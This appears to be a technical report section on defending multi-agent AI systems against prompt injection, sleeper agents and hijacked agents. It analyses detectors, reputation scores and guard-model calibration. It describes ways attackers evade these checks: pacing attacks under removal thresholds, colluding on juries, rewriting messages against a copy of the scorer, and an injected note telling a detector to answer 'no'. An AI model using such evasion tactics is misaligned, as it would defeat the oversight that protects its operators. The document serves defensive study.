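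The research agent's false report scores well on all six dimensions. It is relevant to the agent's task, states one thing plainly, and contains no grammatical error, contradiction or prejudice. Its claim is false, but the scorer's training data doesn't include the supplier's new account number, and a Google search is unlikely to find it. The filter may still flag the report by chance, but nothing in the false version makes it more likely to be flagged than the genuine one.

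This limit applies to any score computed from the text and context alone. By Bayes' rule, a message x changes the odds that a claim is true by the factor

P(x | true) / P(x | false)

If a false report is as likely as a genuine one to have this wording, the factor is 1, and the best possible score is the share of reported bank changes that are genuine. To do better, the system needs evidence that would differ between the two cases, such as the supplier's answer to a phone call. A sender's past record is also evidence. According to *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 picked the most reliable of four peers over 85% of the time when they could see earlier interactions.

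Grice's theory doesn't close the gap, because it describes what listeners expect from a cooperative speaker, and a liar exploits those expectations. Under Grice's maxim of "quality", speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack evidence for, whereas in A-Trust "quality" means fluent, correct writing. The research agent even satisfies Grice's maxim, because it has evidence for its claim and no reason to doubt it.

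*Verification Required* (2026) measures these properties separately in messages between agents: false claims the receiver could verify, false claims it could not, and how convincing the sender's justification is. A-Trust rejects a message that fails on any one dimension, so polished writing cannot make up for a false claim, but it can also reject an honest message for bad style. For example, an error log full of fragments might fail on quality even though the agent needs it.

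He et al. accept that subtle messages resembling harmless ones may pass, but argue that such messages usually do limited damage. That may be true when agents discuss physics questions, because a weak error has to persuade other agents before it does harm. In a payment system, though, a message with a plausible but wrong eight-digit account number can send $40,000 to the wrong account.

The differences in attention that the regressions learned from may also partly reflect the length of the messages, or the source of each class of message. The attention weights on a message of n tokens add up to at most 1, so neither their mean nor their geometric mean can exceed 1/n. That limit is 0.1 for a ten-token message and 0.005 for a 200-token one. The published samples differ greatly in length. The harmless one is a 140-word explanation of natural selection, and the false claim is "Kim Jong-il is alive."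 He and colleagues report no test that holds length constant. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the irrelevant sample is also long, and irrelevance is the violation that A-Trust detects best.

### Later work on internal signals

Several papers from 2026 test whether internal signals still work on newer models and realistic tasks. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) examines Attention Tracker, an earlier detector that measures how far attention shifts from the user's instruction to outside data. On AgentDojo's long, structured tool outputs, Attention Tracker did little better than chance for most model families. A linear classifier over individual attention heads, which is closer to A-Trust, improved detection but performed poorly on AgentDojo when trained on other data. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and the AgentDojo test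 used only 51 samples.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) got much better results from Attention Tracker on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They reported AUROC, the chance that a random attack is scored as more suspicious than a random harmless input, where 0.5 is guessing. Attention Tracker scored 0.949 on attacks that the Qwen model followed, but only 0.691 on those it ignored. PIShield, a detector that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, scored 0.637 on the followed attacks and 0.898 on the ignored ones. Attention Tracker seems to measure how much the outside text influences the model, while PIShield seems to measure whether the text contains an injection.

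Gupta and Tembey explicitly labelled the user's task and the outside content in their prompts, which probably explains part of the contrast with AgentDojo. They also cite a case study in which length, position or surface appearance could explain a detector's apparent success, which makes the missing length test for A-Trust more important. Measuring influence on the model would not expose the false account number, because a genuine number should influence the payment agent just as much.

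Other methods learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) average the internal states of agents during harmless work, then measure how far an agent's state is from that average each time it writes a message. With gpt-oss-20b, their method detected 92% to 95% of compromised agents, with a false-flag rate of 4% to 7%. Some of the attacks copied the format and style of harmless messages. The researchers leave open how to handle attackers who shift an agent's state gradually.

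Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, score each message before delivery. Their software simulates how the message would spread between agents, and flags it if the simulated result differs too much from normal communication. In tests with GPT-4o-mini agents, average attack success fell from 34.62% to 5.37%. The threshold depends only on harmless examples:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

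MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of an example from the median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. Unlike A-Trust's objective, this rule is meant to keep false flags rare without assuming anything about the attacks. But it may also flag honest messages that are unusual, such as notice of a genuine change of bank.

A detector can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate at the thresholds a company could tolerate. *AgentDecept* (2026) used the internal states of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, to look for falsification in records of Gemini agents. The detector's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the records with falsification at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%.

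A sending model's internal states can reveal something its text does not. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth et al., 2026) describes two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, though one of them does have it. Small classifiers trained on a model's internal states distinguished its true hidden goal from others with an AUROC of up to 0.997. A company could use such a detector to catch an agent that lies about a bank account. It would not help with the research agent, which is accurately reporting what the supplier's API returned.

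## Scoring an agent by its record

A false message may read like a true one, but the sender's past conduct is separate evidence of whether to trust it. A reputation score uses that conduct to estimate how an agent will behave next. Online marketplaces needed such scores long before AI agents did, because their buyers deal with strangers. Some of the methods now proposed for agents use the same mathematics.

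### Counting good and bad interactions

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, start from interactions with two possible outcomes, good and bad. They assume that an agent behaves well with some unknown probability, and they estimate that probability from its record. Before the first interaction, every value between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely, which statisticians write as Beta(1, 1). After r good interactions and s bad ones, the distribution is Beta(r + 1, s + 1), and the score is its mean:

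T = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

A new agent scores 0.5. After 50 good interactions it scores 51/52, or 0.98. If it then carries out one attack, the score falls only to 51/53, or 0.96.

That small drop is correct if the agent misbehaves at a fixed rate, because one bad result in 51 is then weak evidence against it. But hijacking changes an agent's behaviour, so the rate isn't fixed. A designer can allow for this by counting an attack as several bad interactions. If it counts as 20, the score falls to 51/72, or 0.71, and the agent needs 1,020 more good interactions to regain its old score, compared with 51 if the attack counts once.

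With the heavier penalty, though, the score no longer estimates how often the agent behaves well. This agent has behaved well 98% of the time, but its score of 0.71 reflects a decision about how seriously to treat an attack.

### Trust that rises slowly and falls sharply

DynaTrust uses this kind of penalty against "sleeper agents", which behave well until a trigger appears. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, describe how it handles each instruction that one agent sends another:

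1. A small language model classifies the instruction as benign, ambiguous or harmful. Clearly benign instructions go straight through.
2. For the rest, DynaTrust assembles a jury of agents whose roles suit the topic and whose trust scores are high enough. Each juror rates the risk from 0 to 1 and states its confidence, and a rating above 0.85 counts as a vote to block.
3. DynaTrust weights each vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by its confidence, and passes or blocks the instruction.
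4. It then updates the sender's trust score.

The update rule is

α ← α + ωr
β ← β + ωΨ(1 − r)
T = α / (α + β)

Here r is 1 if the audit found the instruction safe and 0 if not. The weight ω is larger for critical tasks such as writing code. The penalty for unsafe conduct, Ψ, is much greater than 1, but the paper gives no value for it.

If an agent's trust score T falls below a threshold such as 0.3, DynaTrust cuts its connections to all other agents. DynaTrust then replaces it with a replica that has the same role and a clean trust score, but none of the old agent's memory.

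The rule does not discount old behavior, so a long good record protects an agent. Suppose Ψ is 20 and ω is always 1. An agent with 50 safe instructions on record drops below 0.3 after six detected attacks, but one with 500 stays connected even after 58. In the long run, DynaTrust isolates an agent only if the audits find more than about 10% of its instructions unsafe.

In a case study by Li and colleagues, DynaTrust was also slow to isolate a sleeper agent. They followed one system for 100 turns that included 20 attacks. The sleeper agent's trust score dropped sharply at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered between attacks. DynaTrust isolated the agent only at turn 69, when its score reached 0.226. Attacks don't necessarily get through during this delay, because DynaTrust still audits each instruction. But the delay doesn't fit well with the paper's statement that a single malicious action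 can make trust collapse.

In the main tests, agents built with four software frameworks and five models wrote code together. The workload had five ordinary programming tasks for every attack trigger. The table shows the averages. Its figures for blocked attacks exclude those that the agents' own models refused.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
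|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

AgentShield, an earlier defence, blocked 48.7%. Li and colleagues call the second row "zero-trust", but NIST's principle requires a fresh check of each request and does not require expelling a subject that fails one. The comparison is between two penalties. Under the milder one, protection was 2.4 percentage points lower and the share of work completed was 18.4 points higher.

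Li and colleagues also ran DynaTrust without trust updates to isolate the effect of the record. Averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model, it blocked about 80% of attacks instead of 92%, and wrongly flagged 6.6% of tasks instead of 2.4%. The record therefore reduced both missed attacks and false alarms. The 80% blocked by the rest of the system is harder to explain, since the small auditing model alone blocked less than 10% and the jury alone less than 50%. Part of the gain may come from isolating agents, which also stops their later attacks.

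The attacks were fairly easy to recognise. A copy of Mistral-7B wrote them from a public collection of harmful requests, and a compressed version of the same model did the first audit. A record also contains only what the audits detect. If the research agent passed on the attacker's account number, DynaTrust would probably record a safe message and raise the agent's score.

### How much of the past to count

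An agent's behaviour can change, so recent conduct may deserve more weight. Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the earlier counts each time a new result arrives. At λ = 0.9, the counts cannot total more than 10, so the highest possible score is 11/12, or 0.92. One bad interaction then lowers it to 0.83, and 20 more good interactions bring it back to 0.91. Forgetting makes the score drop faster after an attack but also recover faster.

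SGTO-MAS, a system that chooses which agents should work on a query, builds forgetting into its main rule. Jamshidi (2026), in *SGTO-MAS*, gives the update as

T(t + 1) = λT(t) + (1 − λ)(S(t) − R(t))

S measures how well the agent followed its rules in the latest round. R is a penalty for inventing facts, using tools unsafely, leaking data and obeying malicious instructions. The software keeps the result between 0 and 1.

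Suppose λ is 0.9, and an agent with a score of 0.98 has a round in which S − R is 0. Its score falls to 0.88, and it needs 17 perfect rounds to recover. A sleeper that can wait 17 rounds between attacks would therefore regain its score each time, unless the penalty R is large. Under the beta score with a penalty of 20, recovery took 1,020 interactions.

The rule also has a weakness with new agents, since a few good rounds can produce a high score on very little evidence. Jamshidi's correction multiplies the score by a factor that grows with the number of interactions n:

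T̃ = T(1 − e^(−n/ς))

The constant ς sets how much history an agent needs before its corrected score approaches its raw score. If ς is 20, an agent with a raw score of 0.9 has a corrected score of 0.20 after five interactions and 0.86 after 60. The correction is sensible, but the formulas that choose agents and weight their answers, as the paper describes them, use the uncorrected score T, so the correction doesn't affect those decisions.

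Jamshidi did not deliberately include a bad agent to see whether its score fell, so the tests give little evidence of whether the scores identify bad agents. The score also hardly varied. Over 500 runs with a pool of 20 agents, average trust was 0.406 and the minimum was 0.400. Removing the trust model lowered the system's decision score by 5.9% and raised its risk measure by 13.3%. But the decision score is calculated partly from trust, which also helps explain the correlation of 0.982 between the two.

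### Removing agents whose messages keep failing

He et al. use a simpler record. For each message an agent sends, their system stores the time, the six A-Trust scores and whether each score crossed its threshold. The system reviews the agent's latest 20 queries and removes the agent if A-Trust flagged more than 80% of its messages.

This policy removed every malicious agent in all 48 combinations of attack, communication structure and task. It removed no agents in the 12 settings without an attack. These results look too good at first. In the chain of agents answering physics questions, A-Trust caught only 77.5% of messages from the AutoTransform attack. If the agent sends one message per query and the detections are independent, at least 17 of its 20 messages must be flagged:

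P(X ≥ 17) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.775ᵏ × 0.225²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k = 17 to 20
≈ 0.31

A single review would therefore remove this attacker only 31% of the time. More messages per query would not help, because the average detection rate is below 80%. With five, the chance of removal falls to about 24%.

He and colleagues do not explain the difference, but repeated reviews could account for it. The policy looks at the most recent 20 queries, so the window presumably moves forward as new queries arrive, and the attacker must pass every review to stay. The chance of removal is at least 84% after 100 queries and 99.99% after 500, even counting only windows that do not overlap.

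The published success rates are consistent with this. On the 500 mathematics problems, the AiTM attack on the chain succeeded 18.4% of the time with message filtering alone, and 1.0% when the system also removed agents. If the attack succeeded 18.4% of the time until the system removed the agent, and never afterwards, the agent lasted about 27 queries (500 × 1.0/18.4), soon after the first window of 20 was full.

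Removal helped much less against the other three attacks, which cause errors instead of refusals. Compared with filtering alone, it lowered the error rate by an average of 0.9 percentage points across the 36 settings. The error rate was still about four percentage points higher than without an attack. The system may simply do worse with one fewer agent, but He and colleagues did not test that separately.

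The 100% figure also includes agents that had done nothing wrong. AiTM rewrites an honest agent's messages in transit, so in those tests the system removed the agent that was attacked. Removing it does stop the refusals, but a signature check would have shown that the messages were altered after the agent sent them.

An attacker can avoid removal by misbehaving less often. Suppose an agent sends one message per query and only 10 of every 20 are harmful. Even if A-Trust flags all 10, it must also flag seven of the 10 harmless ones to reach the 17 needed for removal. At a false-flag rate of 7%, the chance is less than one in a million. He et al. argue that the records would expose an agent that first behaves well and then attacks in a short burst. They did not test this, and a burst of 16 harmful messages would not by itself trigger removal.

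A lower bar would catch more of these attackers but would also remove more honest agents. If A-Trust wrongly flags 8% of an honest agent's messages, and an agent is removed once six of 20 messages are flagged, the honest agent has about a 0.4% chance of removal in any one window and at least a 9% chance over 500 queries. The clean tests also don't show how often honest agents would be removed during an attack, when they may unknowingly repeat false claims they have read.

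### Good conduct followed by one large betrayal

Someone can build a good reputation and later exploit it to cheat others. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up by praising each other and making honest sales. The sale failed only because the buyer became suspicious.

One defense is to weight each interaction by its value. If a sale of $1,000 counts as one good interaction, 50 sales of $20 together also count as one. The seller's score is then 2/3, or 0.67, instead of 0.98. An attacker has to do more honest business to build a reputation for one large fraud, but a patient attacker can still do it.

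A heavier penalty for betrayal may not deter it. Human sellers usually have a reason to protect their ratings, because they want to trade again. Someone who hijacks the payment agent to steal $40,000 has no further use for its reputation. An AI agent's record is therefore mainly useful for predicting its behaviour, and the prediction can fail exactly when that behaviour changes.

The prediction also depends on which interactions the record counts. Suppose the company has made 36 monthly payments to its supplier, and the API returned the correct account number each time. The API's score is 37/38, or 0.97. But all 36 responses repeated a number the company already had. If the company keeps a separate record for changes of bank account, the API has no history there and gets the starting score of 0.5, which is a much better description of what the company knows. However, separate records contain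 fewer interactions, so many scores stay close to the starting score.

### New identities and newcomers

An agent with a bad record can try to return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) study this problem with game theory in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They find that cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from players with good reputations, because a player then loses something by starting again. They also prove that when people can change names freely, no other stable arrangement supports much more cooperation. Honest newcomers therefore have to accept poor treatment that only dishonest ones deserve.

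The starting score involves the same choice. An agent gains from a new identity whenever a newcomer scores higher than it does, so a high starting score helps newcomers but also rewards agents that discard a bad record.

| Method | A newcomer's position | When a new identity pays |
|---|---|---|
| Beta score | 0.5 | When the old score is below 0.5 |
| DynaTrust | 1.0 | After any recorded violation |
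| SGTO-MAS, with the correction | 0 | Never, on score alone |
| A-Trust's records | No removal during the first 20 queries | Just before removal |

A new agent that starts at 0 may never get to build a record if the system only gives work to agents with high scores. A company could give it low-value tasks first, or have it work alongside an established agent and compare their results.

van Deursen, in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on Friedman and Resnick's paper, lists two other remedies: payments for identifiers, and commitments to an identifier. A fee makes it expensive to start again, but it also keeps out honest agents that cannot afford it.

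The problem is easier to solve inside one company. Jøsang and Ismail assume that the system authenticates every agent and that no agent can change its identity, and an administrator who issues all the keys can largely ensure both. The company has no such control over outside agents it meets through a protocol such as A2A, unless it ties their records to something hard to replace, such as the verified business that operates them.

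### Agents that vouch for each other

When agents rate one another, a group can exchange good ratings. Jøsang and Ismail therefore give less weight to ratings from agents with a weak record. If the rater has r₁ good and s₁ bad interactions, and reports r₂ good and s₂ bad interactions with the target, the system adds only this much to the target's good count:

r = 2r₁r₂ / ((s₁ + 2)(r₂ + s₂ + 2) + 2r₁)

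One good report from a rater with 50 good interactions and no bad ones adds 0.94. The same report adds 0.29 if the rater has three good and three bad interactions, and nothing if the rater has no history, so a group of new accounts cannot create a reputation by itself. But the men on eBay had made real sales, so their praise for each other would still have counted. The formula also assumes that an agent that does its own job well rates others honestly, which may not be true.

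EigenTrust, an algorithm from 2003 for file-sharing networks that Li and colleagues cite, looks at the whole network of ratings. Each participant divides its trust among the others according to its experience with them, and a participant's overall score depends on the scores of those who trust it:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here t is the list of overall scores, C shows how each participant divides its trust, and p gives extra weight to a few participants trusted from the start. The constant a sets how much extra weight they get.

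Consider a ring of colluders who trust only each other, none of whom is in the starting group. If outsiders send the ring an amount f of trust, its total x satisfies x = (1 − a)(x + f), so

x = f(1 − a) / a

If no outsiders trust the ring, its score is zero, however highly its members rate each other. But if outsiders give it trust f and a = 0.1, the ring ends up with 9f, ten times what it would have if its members sent their trust back to outsiders. So a single colluder that earns real trust can lift the whole group. A larger a reduces this effect but gives more power to the starting group, which the company must then protect.

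DynaTrust's jury is open to a similar attack. Li and colleagues accept that a coordinated group could approve its own members' instructions if it dominated the jury for some topic. Jurors also report their own confidence, so a colluder can increase its weight by claiming to be certain. If two honest jurors, each with a trust score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5, vote to block an instruction, one colluder with the same trust score and a confidence of 1 can match their combined weight by voting to pass it. A company can reduce the risk by drawing jurors from different models and operators, or by using only checks whose results no agent can influence.

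### When the record describes a different agent

An agent's record is kept under its name, but the agent behind that name can change. Suppose a research agent has 50 good interactions and a score of 0.98, and then the company running it replaces its model. Those interactions show how the old model behaved with the agent's instructions and tools. The new model may be better on average and still fail in new ways. Changes to the agent's instructions, tools or memory raise the same problem.

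The company could store each record with a hash of the agent's configuration and the exact model version, and start a new record when either changes. But after a minor update, a full reset discards useful evidence and returns the score to 0.5. The company could instead carry over part of the old counts. If it keeps 10% of them, the 50 good interactions become five, and the updated agent starts at 6/7, or 0.86. The right share depends on how similar the two versions are, which the company can estimate by running both on the same test tasks, including attacks.

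DynaTrust's replicas start with a new record, though much of the agent may be the same. Discarding the old agent's memory should work if a malicious instruction stored there caused the bad behaviour. But if the trigger is in the model itself and the replica runs on the same model, the replica is the same sleeper agent with a new identity. In the case study, the replica had a score of about 0.95 within three turns of the old agent's removal.

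## Why trust scores are hard to calibrate

It is tempting to read the DynaTrust replica's score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that its next instruction is safe, but the number also depends on the starting score and weights that DynaTrust's designers chose. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted event happens. For a score that estimates the chance that a message is bad, this means that for every value p,

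P(bad | score = p) = p

so that, for example, 90% of messages scored 0.9 turn out to be bad. As with A-Trust, a high score here means low trust.

### Calibration and ranking

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts messages into groups with similar scores and finds the gap in each group between the average score and the share of messages that were bad. The ECE is the average gap, with each group weighted by its size:

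ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |average score in group k − share bad in group k|

Suppose the company scores 1,000 messages and later finds out which were bad.

| Score | Messages | Bad | Share bad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 800 | 8 | 1% | 9 points |
| 0.50 | 150 | 15 | 10% | 40 points |
| 0.90 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 50 points |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.157, so the scores are wrong by about 16 percentage points on average. They still rank the messages sensibly, so an employee with time to check 50 messages should check the 50 that scored 0.90, even though most of those are harmless.

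If the company replaces the three scores with 0.01, 0.10 and 0.40, the ECE falls to zero and the order stays the same. A score of 0.043 for every message is also perfectly calibrated, because 43 of the 1,000 messages are bad, but the company can't use it to choose which messages to check.

The Brier score penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between each message's score and its outcome, which is 1 for a bad message and 0 for a good one.

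| Scores given to the three groups | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.157 | 0.85 | 0.076 |
| 0.01, 0.10, 0.40 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.033 |
| 0.043 for every message | 0 | 0.50 | 0.041 |

Lower values are better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. The original trust scores have a worse Brier score than the constant score, which is the same for every message, even though only the original scores contain information about which messages are bad.

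### When bad messages are rare

Suppose a check detects 84% of bad messages and flags 7% of good ones, which is roughly how A-Trust did in the chain of agents answering physics questions. If 100 of 100,000 messages are bad, the check flags 84 of them and 6,993 of the good ones, so only about 1.2% of its flags are right. If 10,000 are bad, the same check flags 8,400 of them and 6,300 of the good ones, so 57% of its flags are right.

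Bayes' rule explains the difference. If D is the detection rate and F the false-flag rate, then

odds after a flag = odds before it × D / F

Here D/F is 12, so a flag always multiplies the odds that a message is bad by 12. But if the odds start at 1 to 999, they rise only to 12 to 999.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In his example, a computer installation writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of the alarms are true. If detection drops to 70%, 58% are still true. But with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% are true, even with perfect detection. The false-alarm rate therefore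 matters far more than the detection rate.

Axelsson's inputs were assumptions, but developers have since had the same problem in practice. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious commands that raised many more false alarms than its developers expected, which they traced to the base rate. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still doesn't clearly understand how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be.

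The base rate affects scores as well as flags. A-Trust's regressions learned from equal numbers of messages with and without a violation, so at best their probabilities are right where half of all messages contain one. A company can correct for this:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (actual base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

If a model trained on equal numbers of good and bad messages gives a message a 0.9 probability of being bad, the odds are 9 to 1. If only one message in 1,000 is bad in actual use, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. The correction assumes that good and bad messages each look as they did in training, and that the company knows what share of its messages are bad.

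The base rate is hard to learn from the flags. In the example with 100 bad messages, the check flags 7.077% of all messages, compared with 7% if there were no bad messages. If the company believes the false-flag rate is 7% but it is 7.2%, a month without attacks will look like a month in which one message in 385 was bad.

### Measurements on guard models

Guard models are language models that classify a user's prompt or another model's response as safe or unsafe. Developers usually get a probability from the weights the model gives to "safe" and "unsafe" as its next output. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) of any model was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. Most of the models were overconfident, making the majority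 of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. ECE also varied widely, even for the same model. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another.

Newer models haven't solved the problem. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested four prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 examples: GPT-5.5, which stated a probability of attack in words; Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities; and the two Prompt Guard 2 classifiers. The arrows in the table show the effect of temperature scaling, a correction explained below.

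| Detector | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 0.221 → 0.269 | 0.163 → 0.165 |
| Jev | 0.871 | 0.541 | 0.440 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.757 | 0.821 → 0.571 | 0.817 → 0.439 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0.714 | 0.801 → 0.607 | 0.794 → 0.495 |

These errors are large partly because 88.2% of the examples were attacks. A detector that gave every example a score of 0.882 would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.104, better than any in the table. Lan and colleagues warn that the figures don't carry over to a company where attacks are rare. But they do show that training a model for calibration doesn't make it calibrated on new data, and that a model's stated probability needs checking like any other score.

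The larger Prompt Guard model also shows that a model can rank inputs fairly well and still have a useless threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 6.8% of attacks and 10.0% of harmless inputs. On this mix of data, a flagged input was therefore slightly less likely to be an attack than an input picked at random.

When attacks are rare, a detector can miss all of them and still have a low expected calibration error (ECE). If a detector gives all 100,000 messages an attack score of zero and 100 of them are attacks, its ECE is only 0.001. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) proves more generally that m confidently missed attacks among N messages add at most m/N to the ECE.

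One of his tests used 60 harmful instructions hidden in documents and 778 harmless documents. The larger Prompt Guard model had an ECE of 0.062 on the whole set, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The second figure means that the attacks had an average score of only about 0.09, which can't be seen from the overall ECE. It isn't a calibration error in the sense defined above, since even the perfectly calibrated score of 0.043 would have an ECE of 0.957 on bad messages alone.

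Biswas also reports that detectors rate the attacks they miss as almost certainly safe. This result is largely due to his test, which counted an attack as missed only if it scored below a threshold of between 0.004 and 0.028. Lan and colleagues provide better evidence because they counted any attack scored below 0.5 as missed, and the larger Prompt Guard model still gave its missed attacks an average score of 0.011.

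### Attackers who respond to the score

A calibrated score reflects how often similar messages were bad in the past, and an attacker can change how often they are bad in the future. Suppose 50,000 messages scored below 0.01 last month and 50 of them were bad, a rate of 0.1%. An attacker with a copy of the scorer then rewrites messages until they score below 0.01, and sends 500 of them. The rate among low-scoring messages rises to 1.1%, although the scorer was accurate last month and has not changed.

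A company's past messages are a weaker guide for calibrating trust scores than past weather is for calibrating forecasts. Forecasts don't affect the weather, but attackers can adapt once they learn how a score behaves, and the people behind the past attacks may not have known this yet.

Guard models already showed signs of this in 2024, when Liu and colleagues tested them on jailbreaks, prompts rewritten to get around a model's safety training. WildGuard had the best average ECE on ordinary prompts, but its ECE on the jailbreaks was 34.9%. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are right, was still 92.8%, so its classifications alone would not have revealed the change in calibration.

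An attacker can also include text meant to mislead the scorer. Biswas added a note to about 210 malicious inputs, telling the detector that the content was verified as safe and that it should answer "no". A judge based on Qwen2.5-7B missed 70.8% of the inputs without the note and 80.9% with it. Two trained classifiers, however, caught far more of the attacks with the note than without it. The larger Prompt Guard model's miss rate fell from 55.7% to 4.3%. An attacker who knows which scorer a company uses can therefore choose a trick that is likely to work on it.

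### Changes in models, tools and tasks

Scores can also lose their meaning without an attack. The company might connect the research agent to a tool that returns whole contracts, when its scorer has only processed short API responses. Biswas measured the effect of such changes by setting each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applying that threshold to other kinds of text. The "hijack" instructions in the table were hidden in documents and told the model to do something harmless in itself, such as translate or encode its output.

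| Detector | False flags, prompts | False flags, documents | Jailbreaks missed | Hijack instructions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 1.0% | 39.7% | 13.6% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0% | 14.5% | 1.0% | 69.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 1.0% | 2.7% | 8.3% | 96.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 1.0% | 0.1% | 8.1% | 80.5% |

The ProtectAI and Qwen detectors both did badly on hijack instructions, but for different reasons. Qwen's AUROC was 0.909, so it usually gave the attacks higher scores than the harmless documents. Its scores for both were lower than its scores for prompts, so a lower threshold would have caught many more attacks. ProtectAI's AUROC was 0.424, slightly worse than guessing, so no threshold would have made it useful.

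Retraining a scorer can also change which threshold works best. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained one type of detector five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A company that updates its scorer but keeps the old threshold may therefore get quite different decisions.

Even if the scorer stays the same, its calibration may change when the agents it monitors change. When Liu and colleagues used WildGuard to classify responses to jailbreaks, its ECE was 9.2% for responses written by Qwen and 37.3% for those written by Koala. Similarly, replacing the research agent's model could change what a score of 0.9 means for its messages.

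Switching to the detector that leads a benchmark isn't a reliable solution, as PIGuard's results on BIPIA and AgentDojo showed. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also found that the best detector depended on the kind of data, and that simple models based on word patterns were sometimes competitive with much larger ones.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

To check a trust scorer's calibration, a company has to know which messages were bad, and it needs many labels when bad messages are rare. Suppose the scorer gives each message in a group a 1% chance of being bad. The company would need to label about 1,500 of them to confirm that rate to within half a percentage point. For a group scored at 0.1%, it would need about 15,000 labels to confirm the rate to within 0.05 percentage points.

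The available labels are also a biased sample. If the policy engine blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether the money would have gone to an attacker. If it allows the payment, the company may not learn that the account number was false until the real supplier complains weeks later, if it learns at all.

A check's recorded catch rate rises as more of the attacks it misses go unnoticed. In the earlier example, the check catches 84 of 100 bad messages. If employees investigate every flag and confirm all 84, but only four of the 16 missed messages ever come to light, the company's records will show that the check caught 84 of 88, or 95%.

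Small random audits usually miss the bad messages that the check failed to flag. The check leaves 92,923 messages unflagged, and 16 of them are bad. If employees examine a random 1% of these, they will find 0.16 bad messages on average, and five audits out of six will find none. Auditing a larger share of the messages that could cause large losses makes better use of their time, provided the company corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates rates.

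Treating every flagged message as a confirmed attack would be worse. In this example almost 99% of the flagged messages are good, so a new detector trained on those labels would learn to repeat the old one's false flags. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) calls this silent contamination and measures it in a deployed data set whose true labels the researchers could recover.

Calibrating a trust score also requires deciding whether it should estimate the chance that a message contains an injection or the chance that an attack succeeds. Biswas tried his document injections on two small Qwen models with no other defence, and only 41% and 43% of them worked. A score that correctly estimates the chance of an injection would therefore be more than twice the chance of a successful attack. The injections that the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught, so the detectors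 weren't better at catching the dangerous ones.

### Signals that repeat one another

A policy engine may combine several checks, such as an injection classifier, a judge model and the sender's record. If the checks are independent given whether the message is bad, each flag multiplies the odds by its own ratio:

odds after all flags = odds before × (D₁/F₁) × (D₂/F₂) × …

Suppose one message in 1,000 is bad, and each check has the same 84% and 7% rates as before. The next table compares independent checks with checks that always agree because they rely on the same feature of the text.

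| Checks that flag the message | Chance it is bad, if independent | Chance it is bad, if they always agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 63.4% | 1.2% |

An engine that assumes independence would report a 63% chance when the true figure could be as low as 1.2%. Real checks usually fall between the two columns. The same mistake can make the engine too confident that a message is safe when three checks pass it because they all miss the same kind of attack.

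Results on the hijack instructions suggest that such blind spots are common. The three trained detectors in Biswas's test came from two developers, and each missed a larger share of these instructions than of any other hidden-instruction or jailbreak attack the test compared them on. If their misses were independent, all three would miss 46% of the hijack instructions. If their misses overlapped as much as possible, all three would miss 69%.

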